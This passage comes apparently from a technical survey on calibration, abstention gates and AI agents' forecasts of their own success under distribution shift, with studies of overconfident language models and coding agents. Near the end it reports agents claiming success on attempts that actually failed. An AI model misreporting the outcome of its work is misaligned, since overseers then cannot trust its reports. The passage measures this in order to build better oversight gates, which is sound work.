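The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit. Pixel values can't, so it doesn't directly cover images, as Hein and colleagues point out. It applies even less to language models, because their inputs are sequences of tokens from a fixed vocabulary and most of them rescale their internal activity at every layer, so no prompt can keep moving outwards along a line. The theorem does show that fitting the training data well doesn't limit confidence elsewhere, but not that a language model will be overconfident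 about an unfamiliar bug. Experiments are needed to find out whether a particular model is too confident on new inputs.

### Calibration under growing shift

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues ran the standard early experiment in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019). They trained networks to classify photographs, then degraded the test photographs with 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur, at five strengths each. The table gives the median and 75th-percentile calibration error across the corrupted test sets. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten categories, and ImageNet contains larger ones in a thousand.

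| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, 75th percentile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Single network, rescaled | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Average of ten networks | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Rescaling on clean photographs helped with mild corruptions but much less with severe ones. On a different task, predicting clicks on advertisements, the rescaled network had a slightly worse Brier score than the original when the researchers replaced some of the input categories with random ones.

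Averaging ten networks worked best on most tasks. Networks that start from different random weights tend to agree on inputs like the training data and disagree on others, so their average is less confident on unfamiliar inputs. El-Yaniv and Wiener studied a learner that relies on the same idea, acting only where all the rules that fit its data agree. But ten networks are a small sample of the rules that fit, and they can all be wrong in the same way on unfamiliar inputs. Ovadia and colleagues trained networks to recognise ten classes of bacteria from DNA, then tested them on data that also included DNA from 60 other classes. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of the predictions made with at least 90% confidence were right.

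*Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (Kamath, Jia and Liang, 2020) examined how such miscalibration affects a gate. The study used BERT, an early language model, trained to find answers in Wikipedia passages. Half of the test questions were of this kind, and half came from one of five other collections, such as news and trivia. The model answered 81% of the familiar questions correctly, but only 18% to 48% of those from the other collections.

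The model assigned lower probabilities to its answers on unfamiliar questions, but not low enough. At a probability of 60%, it was right about 80% of the time on familiar questions and 45% of the time on unfamiliar ones. A gate with a single threshold treats the two alike. When Kamath and colleagues set the threshold so that 80% of the released answers were right, the gate released answers to 48.2% of the questions. Among the released answers, accuracy was 92% on familiar questions and only 58% on unfamiliar ones.

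Adding a second, simple classifier, trained to predict whether the model's answer was right, improved the gate. Its inputs were the length of the passage, the length of the answer and the model's five highest probabilities. With labels from familiar questions only, the share of questions answered at 80% accuracy rose to 53.7%. It rose to 56.1% when half the labels came from an unfamiliar collection different from the one in the test, so training on one kind of unfamiliar question helped a little with another. But a perfect gate would have answered 74.9%, and the improved gate was still right on only about 60% of the unfamiliar questions it answered.

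The classifier helped most when the test mixed familiar and unfamiliar questions. When the questions were all familiar or all unfamiliar, the model's own probability did almost as well. Within each collection, answers with higher probabilities were still more likely to be correct, but the same probability corresponded to different levels of accuracy in different collections.

### Taking evidence away

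An input can also be unfamiliar because part of the usual evidence is missing. In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, Ortiz (2026) gave Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, 300 multiple-choice questions about videos. When the model saw six frames from each video instead of up to 18, its average stated confidence fell only from 83.2% to 80.4%. In a separate run, the average probability it assigned to its favoured option rose from 87.0% to 87.6%. Ortiz concludes that the model doesn't "know when it does not know".

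This comparison doesn't support such a strong conclusion. Confidence should fall only as far as accuracy does, and six frames were enough for most of the questions. Without a gate, the error rate rose only from 23.6% to 27.4%. With a threshold of 71%, the share of questions the model answered fell from 63.7% to 53.7%, and its error rate on those it answered stayed at about 9%. Ortiz's example of overconfidence is a question about how one dog holds another down. The model answered it correctly with 100% confidence after 18 frames and wrongly with 70% confidence after six. The gate would have narrowly rejected the wrong answer.

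Another of Ortiz's comparisons is more worrying. When all six frames came from the first half of the video, accuracy fell by 5.1 percentage points, from 82.4% to 77.3%, but the average probability of the favoured option fell by only 1 point. When they came from the second half, accuracy fell by 3.7 points and the average probability didn't fall. The drops in accuracy amount to 11 to 15 questions out of 300, so their size is uncertain, but the results suggest that confidence barely responded to the loss of half the video.

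The failures are larger when the task itself changes. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested small language models that choose from a list of options. Qwen3-0.6B was right 73.3% of the time on a set of reference tasks, but only 18.4% of the time when sorting bank customers' messages into 77 categories, where its calibration error was 0.47. The larger Qwen3-4B fell from 91.1% to 55.4%, with a calibration error of 0.40. On the bank messages and a set of financial tweets, 30% to 60% of the smaller model's answers were wrong even among the 5% it was most confident about, so no threshold could make a gate useful there. Both models are tiny by late-2026 standards, and leading models would probably find these tasks much easier, but other tasks are unfamiliar to them.

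### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A developer who can't trust a system's confidence on unfamiliar inputs might add a way to detect those inputs, called *out-of-distribution detection*, and have the system abstain when it encounters one. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, found that a classifier's highest class probability worked surprisingly well for detecting both its errors and inputs from other datasets. Later detectors often measure how far an input's internal representation is from those of the training examples.

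Out-of-distribution detection methods can miss inputs that are plainly new. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) points out that they test whether an input produces unusual internal features or an unconfident prediction, not whether it comes from a new distribution. A network trained only to tell cats from dogs may represent a fox much as it represents a dog, because it never had to learn the difference, and in that case the detector won't flag the fox as unusual.

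Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would be a poor way to decide when to rely on a model, because the model can be right on an unfamiliar input and wrong on a familiar one. A coding agent may correctly patch a repository it has never seen if the code follows common conventions, but fail in a well-known library because it misremembers one function. *A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) treats detecting errors and detecting unfamiliar inputs as separate tasks, and notes that researchers had usually tested methods on only one of them.

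Kamath and colleagues measured how much worse a gate performs when it treats unfamiliar questions as ones the model will get wrong. They trained a classifier with the same inputs as their improved gate, but had it predict whether a question was familiar instead of whether the answer was right. At 80% accuracy, a gate based on this classifier let the model answer only 37.9% of the questions, fewer than a gate based on the model's plain probability. It rejected many unfamiliar questions that the model would have answered correctly.

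Saeed and colleagues found the same with language models. An input's distance from the reference data distinguished errors from correct answers little or no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.54 for the smaller model and 0.50 for the larger. Distance was a warning sign for the bank messages, but some knowledge questions resembled the reference data and the models still got them wrong with high confidence. Other shifts did little harm. When some news topics became much more common than others, the smaller model was more accurate than on the reference tasks, and the larger model's accuracy was at most 5 percentage points lower than on those tasks.

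A detector can still warn a developer that a certified threshold may no longer hold and that she should collect new outcome labels. She may need several detectors, because those based on confidence or distance missed the change in news topics, while a simple comparison of how often the model predicted each topic caught it in 95% to 99% of simulated cases.

### Two worlds with the same data

Better detectors and better confidence scores can't remove the basic difficulty. In an invented example, a hospital has records of patients who received between 0 and 10 mg of a drug. Only those who received 5 mg or more recovered. A model trained on these records predicts recovery at any dose from 5 mg up. The hospital then gives new patients 20 to 30 mg, and the model predicts that all of them will recover, although its training records contain no doses above 10 mg.

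The model is right about every new patient if the drug also works at high doses, and wrong about every one if the drug is poisonous above 15 mg. The old records and the new doses are the same in both cases, so any procedure that uses only these will give the same estimate of the model's accuracy, although the true accuracy is 100% in one case and 0% in the other. An estimate of 50% would be 50 points off in either case.

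This holds for any confidence score and for an outside monitor that sees the same data. One new patient's outcome would be enough to tell these two worlds apart, though more computation wouldn't help.

Any doctor would suspect an overdose, because she knows what happened to patients who took too much of other drugs. She is using extra outcome labels and assuming that this drug resembles the others. A language model may have read about overdoses and can use that knowledge in the same way. Self-assessment therefore need not fail on everything new, but its success depends on knowledge or assumptions that connect the new cases to old ones.

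The hospital could at least see that the new doses were unusual, but some shifts can't be seen in the inputs. *Certifying Whether to Adapt* (2026), which studies when to accept an update to a model, includes tests in which the inputs keep the same distribution but their relation to the labels changes. A standard measure of the distance between the old and new inputs is then zero, although the change can determine whether the update helps or harms. A coding agent would face such a shift if a new version of a library broke patches that used to work, because the bug reports and patches would look the same as before.

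### Estimating accuracy without labels

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove the general result in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Suppose a developer knows everything about the old inputs and their labels, and everything about the new inputs except their labels. She can determine the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier on the new inputs only if her assumptions about the shift leave a single possible relation between those inputs and their labels. She could also use that relation to work out the best possible predictor, so estimating accuracy is in general as hard as learning to predict.

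No method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift in the data. Suppose a clinic has records of 1,000 patients, half of them ill. Of the 500 ill patients, 450 have a cough, and so do 150 of the 500 healthy ones. A classifier that labels every patient with a cough as ill is right for 800 of the 1,000. A month later, 840 of the next 1,000 patients have a cough, and nobody has diagnosed them yet. The clinic can't determine from these figures alone how accurate the classifier is on the new patients.

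- If an epidemic has made illness more common, but ill and healthy people cough as often as before, 900 of the new patients must be ill. The classifier is right about 810 of them and about 70 of the 100 healthy patients, an accuracy of 88%.
- If the clinic has started to favour patients who cough, but a cough means the same as before, then 75% of the 840 who cough are ill and 87.5% of the other 160 are healthy. The classifier is right about 630 + 140 patients, an accuracy of 77%.

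The first kind of change is called *label shift* and the second *covariate shift*. Either assumption gives a definite answer, but the records and the number of coughs can't show which assumption is true.

Methods that estimate a model's accuracy from its confidence can still work well on the shifts that developers often meet. Garg and colleagues propose one called Average Thresholded Confidence, which uses old, labelled cases to set a confidence threshold. If the model is right on 80% of those cases, the threshold is the confidence level that 80% of them exceed. The model's estimated accuracy on new, unlabelled cases is the share that exceed the same threshold. On corrupted images, re-collected versions of old test sets and new subgroups of familiar categories, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

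In *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021) found that image classifiers' average confidence on new images overstated their accuracy, but the drop in average confidence from old to new images predicted the drop in accuracy well. Using the drop in confidence reduced the error in predicting accuracy by 46% on image sets such as artistic renditions of familiar objects.

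Both methods assume that confidence and accuracy fall roughly together. This usually happens when blur makes a photograph harder to classify. But in the hospital example, the model might be as confident about 25 mg as about 9 mg, and Average Thresholded Confidence would then estimate an accuracy near 100% in both worlds. The estimates also cover a whole batch of cases, so a developer can use them to decide whether to close a gate, but not to identify which answers are wrong.

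### Rejecting new data or accepting it with a guarantee

In *testable learning with distribution shift*, a learner must prove that its classifier works on new data or else refuse to use it. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, define the problem as follows. The learner receives labelled training examples and unlabelled new inputs. It then either rejects the new data as a whole or accepts them and outputs a classifier. It must meet two conditions with high probability:

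- *Soundness*: if it accepts, the classifier's error rate on the new data is at most ε.
- *Completeness*: if the new inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs, it accepts.

Without the second condition, a learner could satisfy the first by always rejecting.

In the hospital example, suppose the learner can assume that a single cut-off dose separates recovery from non-recovery, for old and new patients alike. In the records, the highest dose without recovery is 4.9 mg and the lowest with recovery is 5.1 mg, so the cut-off lies between them. If 1% of the new doses fall in that range, the learner can be wrong about at most 1% of the new patients, so it accepts. If 30% fall there, it rejects. A real learner must also allow for having seen only a sample of the new doses. Klivans and colleagues use this method for some simple classes of rules. For others, such as decision trees,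 the learner compares averages, variances and similar statistics of the old and new inputs, and rejects if they differ too much.

If the new patients all receive 20 to 30 mg, none of the doses is in the doubtful range, so the learner accepts. If the drug is poisonous at those doses, its predictions are wrong for every patient. The learner's proof is still valid, but the assumption of a single cut-off is false. The learner cannot detect this, because it never receives the new outcomes.

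That assumption pays for most of the guarantee. When no rule in the assumed class fits both the old and the new data perfectly, the guarantee weakens by an amount that depends on

λ = the smallest possible sum of a rule's error rates on the old and new data

Suppose the old doses are spread evenly from 0 to 10 mg. In the poisonous world, the best rule is to predict that nobody recovers. This is wrong for half of the old patients and none of the new ones, so λ is 0.5 and the guarantee is worthless. Klivans and colleagues prove that no learner of this kind can avoid an error that grows with λ. Calculating λ would require labels for the new data.

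The other assumption is that the training inputs follow a convenient distribution, such as a bell curve, which the known algorithms need to run in reasonable time. The new inputs can follow any distribution. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to some neural networks. It requires only that extreme training inputs are rare and that the labels are not too large, but the guarantee still depends on how well a single network can fit both the old and the new data.

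Rejecting a whole batch is also too coarse, because a gate has to decide case by case. *PQ learning* describes a learner that does so. It must rarely abstain on inputs from the training distribution and rarely act wrongly on new ones. The second condition limits errors as a share of all new cases, not of the cases on which the learner acts.

Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, prove that if nothing is assumed about the training distribution, an efficient coarse learner can be turned into an efficient fine-grained one, and vice versa. When a learner rejects a batch, it has in effect found a difference between the old and new inputs, and their method uses such differences to divide the inputs into regions. The system abstains in regions where nearly all the inputs are new and uses its classifier in regions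 where the learner accepts. The remaining regions contain so few new inputs that errors there hardly matter.

Researchers already had strong evidence that PQ learning has no efficient algorithm for *halfspaces*, rules that divide the inputs with a single flat boundary, unless one assumes something about the training distribution. The equivalence means that the same is true of testable learning. The difficulty disappears if, before seeing the new data, the learner can request labels for inputs it chooses.

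The learner may also reject a harmless change, because completeness guarantees acceptance only when the training and test distributions are identical. *Sandwiching Polynomials for Geometric Concepts with Low Intrinsic Dimension* (2026) describes a remedy from a related problem in which training and test data come from the same distribution. There, a *tolerant* learner must also accept when that distribution differs only slightly from the one it assumes.

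### Certified abstention under shift in 2026

Developers of language models have mostly taken a more practical approach, which is to certify a threshold on labelled data, change the inputs, and count how often the error rate exceeds the target. Saeed and colleagues did this with a target of 10%, certified at 90% confidence. They fitted thresholds on the reference tasks, sometimes adding two tasks to stand in for future shifts. They then tested each gate on nine changed sets of questions with three training runs, 27 tests in all. If the guarantee had held for the changed questions, about three of the 27 tests should have exceeded the target.

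| Gate | Over target, Qwen3-0.6B | Share answered | Over target, Qwen3-4B | Share answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest option probability | 15 | 43.4% | 5 | 55.5% |
| Score trained on labelled errors | 5 | 37.9% | 3 | 55.8% |
| Full system, with a separate threshold for unfamiliar inputs | 4 | 33.3% | 6 | 60.1% |
| Full system's score, with the stricter threshold for all inputs | 3 | 32.8% | 2 | 52.7% |

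The choice of score made a large difference for the smaller model. The trained score took account of the number of options, among other things, which matters because a probability of 60% means something different with four options than with 77. Detecting unfamiliar inputs and giving them their own threshold added little. Using the stricter threshold for all inputs worked best, but Saeed and colleagues noticed this only after seeing the results and present it as a finding to be confirmed.

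The gates did much worse when the researchers removed the right option from the list, so that every remaining answer was wrong. The full system abstained on only about 40% of these questions with either model. Saeed and colleagues state that no guarantee is possible for shifts the calibration data don't represent, and the table shows only how the gates did on nine particular changes.

A guarantee about error on new data requires either an assumption or new labels. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) assumes a limit on the size of the shift between old and new data. It bounds the error on new data by the error on old data plus a term that grows with the size of the shift. Because the shift may affect labels as well as inputs, unlabelled data alone cannot confirm that the limit holds.

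*Certifying Whether to Adapt* shows that a developer comparing a model with its updated version needs labels only for inputs on which the two disagree, since their outputs are the same on all others. Its procedure keeps the old model when the evidence for the update is too weak. In one set of tests with data from new geographic areas, accepting updates without this check raised the error rate by up to 2.75 percentage points. The check blocked every update, which prevented the increase in errors but also meant that the model never improved.

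After a shift, the usual remedy for a gate is to certify its threshold again on labelled cases from the new distribution. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many cases are needed. Suppose the target error rate is 10% and the true error rate among accepted cases is 5%. To have an 80% chance of passing the test at 95% confidence, a developer needs 179 accepted and labelled cases. If she wants separate guarantees for 50 groups, such as 50 tools that an agent can use, she needs 450 for each group. If the true error rate is 9%, close to the target, she needs 13,407 for each group.

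## How well agents predict their own success

Labelled cases take more work to collect when the system is an agent, because each one requires a finished task and a check of the result. Asking the agent to forecast its own success would be easier, and a developer can do it before the task starts. But forecasting success on a long task is harder than judging a single answer.

### From one answer to many steps

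Suppose a task has 20 steps, all of which must go right, and an agent gets each step right 95% of the time. If errors are independent, the agent completes the task 36% of the time (0.95^20). If the agent estimates its success rate per step at 97%, it would forecast 54% (0.97^20). An overestimate of 2 percentage points per step becomes an overestimate of almost 20 points for the whole task.

*Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) measured how failures compound in command-line tasks made up of consecutive segments. It tested two 2026 models, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which passed a typical segment 88% of the time, and the weaker GLM-5.3-Flash, which passed 74% of the time. Over six segments, Sonnet passed every segment in 47% of runs and GLM in 16%.

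For most tasks, the chance of success isn't simply the product of the chances of getting each step right, because an agent can notice a mistake and undo it, and many different routes may lead to a working patch. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) gives the variety of routes as a reason to score an agent's confidence against the final outcome instead of the correctness of each step. A forecaster therefore has to estimate whether the agent will recover from mistakes it hasn't made yet, possibly in files it hasn't opened.

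### Forecasts before, during and after the work

In February 2026, Kaddour and colleagues ran the most direct test of how well agents predict their own success. They took 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems whose solutions change 107 lines across four files on average. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, all from late 2025, attempted the tasks. For each model, a separate agent built on the same model then estimated the chance of success. This agent could read and search the code but not run it, so it had no test results.

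The researchers asked for estimates at several points. Before the work, the estimating agent saw only the task and the repository. During the work, it saw the record of the attempt so far, and afterwards it saw the finished patch. In a variant of the last condition, the researchers prompted it to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
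| Actual success | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average forecast before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average forecast after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average forecast after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

All the average forecasts of success were far too high. Across models and methods, 62% of the forecasts for failed attempts were at least 70%, while only 11% of the forecasts for successful attempts were below 30%. Consulting several models would not have exposed the problem, because before starting work all three made the same prediction of success or failure on 87% of the tasks. Only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

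Estimates made before the work tended to rank the tasks better than those made after it. Before trying to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser, for example, the agent gave a 45% chance of success because the exact name of the setting would be hard to find without outside documentation. After seeing a tidy patch, it gave 82%, but the patch failed. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch draws attention away from what made the task difficult.

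The evidence for this pattern is weak, with only 100 tasks and at most 35 successes per model. The 95% interval for GPT-5.2-Codex runs from 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and from 0.46 to 0.70 after it. The difference is in the same direction for all three models, but it isn't statistically significant for any one of them. It is safer to conclude only that seeing the patch did not clearly help.

The agents became less confident as they worked, which Kaddour and colleagues call "cold feet". Between a quarter and three quarters of the way through, the average forecast fell from 67% to 47% for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 58% to 17% for Claude Opus 4.5. Confidence fell about as much on attempts that later succeeded as on those that failed, so the drop would be a poor signal for stopping failing attempts early. Claude's confidence fell by 46 points on successes and 38 on failures. Gemini was a partial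 exception, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 as the work went on.

The late drop made GPT-5.2-Codex look better calibrated, with an error of 0.19 instead of 0.32, only because its forecasts had started too high. *Last Step Matters* (2026) reports a similar failure with computed signals of uncertainty. In tests of five models on long research tasks, early uncertainty did not predict which attempts would fail, probably because agents often abandon one line of search for another, and doubts about the first then have little to do with the final answer.

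### Looking for bugs, and rescaling

Telling the agent to look for bugs reduced its average forecast by 12 to 15 points. When most patches fail, lowering every forecast improves calibration, so Kaddour and colleagues checked whether the forecasts fell more for bad patches than for good ones. For GPT-5.2-Codex they fell almost equally, by 12 points for bad patches and 11 for good ones. For Gemini they fell by 18 and 5 points, and for Claude by 16 and 8, which suggests that these two models found some real bugs, but with so few tasks neither difference is statistically significant. Searching for bugs also more than doubled the cost of an estimate, from $0.23 to $0.52.

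Developers with outcome labels can lower an agent's forecasts overall more easily by rescaling them. Rescaling cut GPT-5.2-Codex's calibration error to 0.01, while the bug-finding prompt only cut it to 0.30. But rescaling didn't make the forecasts any better at ranking likely successes above likely failures. The corrected forecasts therefore have to stay close to the average success rate of 35%, and a gate that requires an 80% chance of success would probably never let anything through.

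Combining forecasts can improve ranking while worsening calibration. Taking the higher of the estimates made before and after the work gave GPT-5.2-Codex its best AUROC, 0.68, and its worst calibration error, 0.44. A developer who planned to rescale the estimates anyway might prefer this overoptimistic combination, although its higher AUROC could be due to chance in a sample of this size.

### Betting on one's own success

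A forecast is useful to a gate only if it improves decisions. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested both forecasts and decisions on Llama, GPT and Claude models from 2024 and 2025, the newest being GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

In the first experiment, models estimated their probability of success on 1,140 short Python tasks before attempting them. The researchers switched off hidden reasoning because a model could otherwise have solved the task before giving its estimate. Every model was overconfident, though most were better than chance at ranking the tasks by how likely they were to solve them. Newer Claude models were less overconfident than older ones, but the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

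In the second experiment, a model received nine job offers in a row, each for a Python task. If it accepted, it earned $1 for a correct program and lost $1 for a wrong one. It stated its chance of success with each decision, and it could see the results of its earlier jobs. Half the tasks came from a pool that all the models had solved and half from a pool that all had failed. Accepting every job would therefore earn nothing on average, as would declining every job, while accepting only the jobs it would get right would earn an average of 50 cents per offer.

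Claude Sonnet 3.5 (October 2024) learned from its losses to accept fewer jobs. By the fifth offer it accepted only about half, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 (April 2025) kept accepting nearly as many as before and made almost nothing. Sonnet improved by being more selective, without getting better at telling which tasks it could solve. Being selective is profitable even when an agent's ranking of tasks is mediocre. For example, an agent that accepts half the offers and can solve 70% of those tasks earns 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.20 dollars, or 20 cents, per offer.

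Barkan and colleagues then asked whether the decisions made sense given the models' own forecasts. For each amount of money a model had won or lost so far, they looked for a threshold of predicted success above which it accepted jobs and below which it declined them. Such thresholds accounted for nearly all the decisions. The models chose badly mainly because their forecasts were too high.

The thresholds also reveal how much a model dislikes losing. At the threshold p, accepting and declining are equally attractive, so if u(w) is the value the model places on having w dollars,

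p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w)

A threshold of 80% would mean that losing a dollar counts four times as much as gaining one. All the models were averse to risk in this sense. The models' consistency in keeping to a threshold supports Barkan and colleagues' conclusion about their rationality. The paper also counts it as a sign of rationality that u always rises with w, but this isn't further evidence, because the equation gives a rising u for any thresholds strictly between 0 and 1.

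Barkan and colleagues' third experiment used 499 longer software tasks from an older benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. After every tool call, the working agent estimated its chance of finishing successfully. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, whereas in Kaddour and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 4.5 became less confident. The studies used different models and tasks, and they also differed in which agent made the estimate. Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues asked a second agent that was reading its record. Nobody has yet isolated the effect of that difference. In both studies, more information about the attempt often failed to improve how well the agents ranked tasks by their chance of success. Only four of Barkan and colleagues' ten models ranked tasks significantly better after finishing than after their first step.

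### When mistakes cost more

Barkan and colleagues kept the stakes equal throughout, but Wang, Zhou and colleagues varied them in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (January 2026). Ten models from 2025, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, answered questions from three tests ranging from school arithmetic to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. The prompt set the scoring at 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining, and a penalty of 0.1 to 100 points for a wrong answer. Under Chow's rule, a model needs at least 50% confidence to answer when the penalty is 1 point, and at least 99% when it is 100.

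The models answered almost every question even when a mistake lost them 100 points, and their stated confidence stayed the same as the penalty changed. Telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to abstain made almost no difference.

This finding is compatible with those of Barkan and colleagues, because a model can apply a threshold consistently and still fail to move it when the stakes change. Barkan and colleagues tested only consistency, so their conclusion that the models were "approximately rational" holds for one-dollar bets, but it would be a mistake to extend it to an agent that may delete a database. The settings also differed in ways that could matter. In the game, the model chose before doing the work and had seen its own losses, while in the later study it read about a penalty, worked out an answer, and then had to decide whether to withhold it. Varying the penalty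 within the job game would show which of these differences matters.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues also applied Chow's rule from outside, using each model's stated confidence to decide whether its answer should count. This improved every model's score. For GPT-5-nano on Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 points or more, the score rose from −0.688 to −0.004 on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. They take this as evidence that the models had useful information about their uncertainty but did not act on it. However, all ten models still scored below zero on this test, and a system that never answered would have scored zero. The rule helped mostly by withholding answers, because the models' confidence was too inflated for it to do more. A developer who wants caution to depend on the stakes should set the threshold outside the model, but she also needs outcome labels to correct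 the confidence scores.

### Small and frontier models on terminal tasks

*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compared how well three models from 2026 forecast their own success on tasks in a computer's command line, such as configuring a server. Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B are small enough to run on a personal device, while GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters and is among the strongest models with public weights. Each model read the task description and forecast its chance of success five times. The researchers then compared its average forecast with its results over up to 32 attempts at each task.

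| Model | Success, TBLite | Forecast too high by | Success, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Forecast too high by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 38 points | 22% | 41 points |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 22 points | 32% | 24 points |
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 13 points | 62% | 15 points |

The largest model, GLM-5.2, was the least overconfident, but this seems to be largely because it succeeded more often. Adding the columns gives average forecasts of about 80%, 77% and 86% on TBLite, the easier set, so all three models predicted roughly the same high rate of success. On one task, Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.2 both gave themselves an 88% chance, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

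Brier scores on TBLite (lower is better) show the same pattern. GLM-5.2 scored 0.21, Tmax-9B 0.30 and Qwen3.5-9B 0.40. Forecasting each model's average success rate for every task would have scored about 0.20, 0.25 and 0.24, respectively. All three models did worse than this baseline, though GLM-5.2 only slightly.

The small models were also weaker at recognising success afterwards. Suvarna and colleagues took 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B at each TBLite task and had each model pick the most promising one. A random pick succeeded 42% of the time, and a perfect judge would have reached 85%. Qwen3.5-9B reached 54% choosing among its own attempts, and GLM-5.2 reached 65%. Given 32 tries at each task, Tmax-9B solved 84% of the tasks at least once and GLM-5.2 solved 92%, so extra attempts largely closed the gap in solving tasks. But an agent can't make full use of extra attempts unless it can tell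 which one worked.

### Training a model to delegate

None of these models had special training in forecasting. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, a paper from June 2026, trained models to choose between solving a question and passing it to a stronger system. They used Qwen3 models from 2025 and OLMo 2 models from 2024, with between 1.7 and 14 billion parameters. The method works as follows:

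1. The model attempts each training question five times.
2. The question counts as solvable if at least one attempt is right in mathematics, or at least three in multiple-choice science.
3. The model sees each question again and decides, before answering, whether to solve or delegate it. Reinforcement learning rewards decisions that match the label.
4. The researchers measure the trained model's ability afresh and judge its decisions against the new results.

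The last step is necessary because training can change the ability the model is supposed to assess. When the researchers trained models only to imitate the labels, the models kept on average just 34% of their original performance in mathematics and 20% in science. Such a model may be right to delegate a question that it could have solved before the training. Reinforcement learning left performance intact and raised Qwen3-4B's decision score in mathematics (an average of the F1 scores for solving and delegating) from 0.51 to 0.80.

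Two further tests suggest that the models had learned something about their own abilities. In the first, models trained only on mathematics or science made better decisions about programming problems, and the smallest model's score rose from 0.36 to as much as 0.64. The second controlled for each programming problem's general difficulty, measured by how often an unrelated model solved it. The decisions still correlated with the model's own success rate, at 0.22 to 0.32. The correlation is modest, but the corresponding figure for the unrelated model was at most 0.09.

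This was useful for dividing work between models. Qwen3-4B answered 69% of mathematics questions correctly on its own and 80% when it could pass questions to a model with 235 billion parameters. Passing the same number of questions at random raised the figure to only 72%. A check before high-stakes actions would need a stricter definition of "solvable", though. A model that solves a problem one time in five has a 67% chance of getting at least one of five attempts right, so it would usually be trained to go ahead. The trained model also answers only yes or no, so the developer can't make it more cautious by raising a threshold.

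Hathidara trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model from 2024, to forecast success on longer tasks, such as finding and moving objects in a simulated house. At each step the agent stated its chance of eventual success, and the reward included a Brier penalty based on how the attempt ended. On recorded attempts from three environments, the AUROC of these forecasts rose from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85.

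Confidence can rank steps correctly for several reasons. The task may be easy, the attempt may be going well, or the agent may be at a step whose number helps predict the outcome. For instance, if failing attempts run longer, a high step number suggests failure. A formula using only the step number and the length of the agent's output reached an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.86, beating the trained confidence in two of the three environments. When Hathidara let the agent act and compared attempts at the same task, most of the gain came from recognising tasks that the agent tends to fail. The confidence was much worse at telling a good attempt from a bad one. Recognising those tasks is enough when deciding whether an agent should start a task, but deciding whether to merge a finished patch requires telling good attempts from bad ones.

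### GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5

The evidence on models from late 2026 is mixed, whereas earlier studies consistently found overconfidence. In *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote programs to control a simulated two-armed robot. Each agent then reported whether it had succeeded, and a hidden program checked whether it had. The results below, calculated from the published counts, treat the agent's report as a gate that accepts an attempt only if the agent reports success. They cover 75 attempts each by GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) and Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), which ran with different supporting software.

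| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5, researchers' software | Claude Opus 5, Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate, all attempts | 27% | 51% | 55% |
| Share of attempts reported as successful | 76% | 65% | 55% |
| Failure rate among those | 5% | 27% | 27% |

Astra's reports would have made a useful filter here. It correctly reported 14 of its 20 failures, wrongly claimed success in 3, and ran out of its allowance before reporting on the other 3. With only 57 reported successes, the true failure rate among them could be as high as 13% at 95% confidence, even if the attempts were independent. The result also does not carry over to code. As a reviewer in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), Astra accepted 40% of wrong solutions and rejected 58% of correct ones, which is close to guessing.

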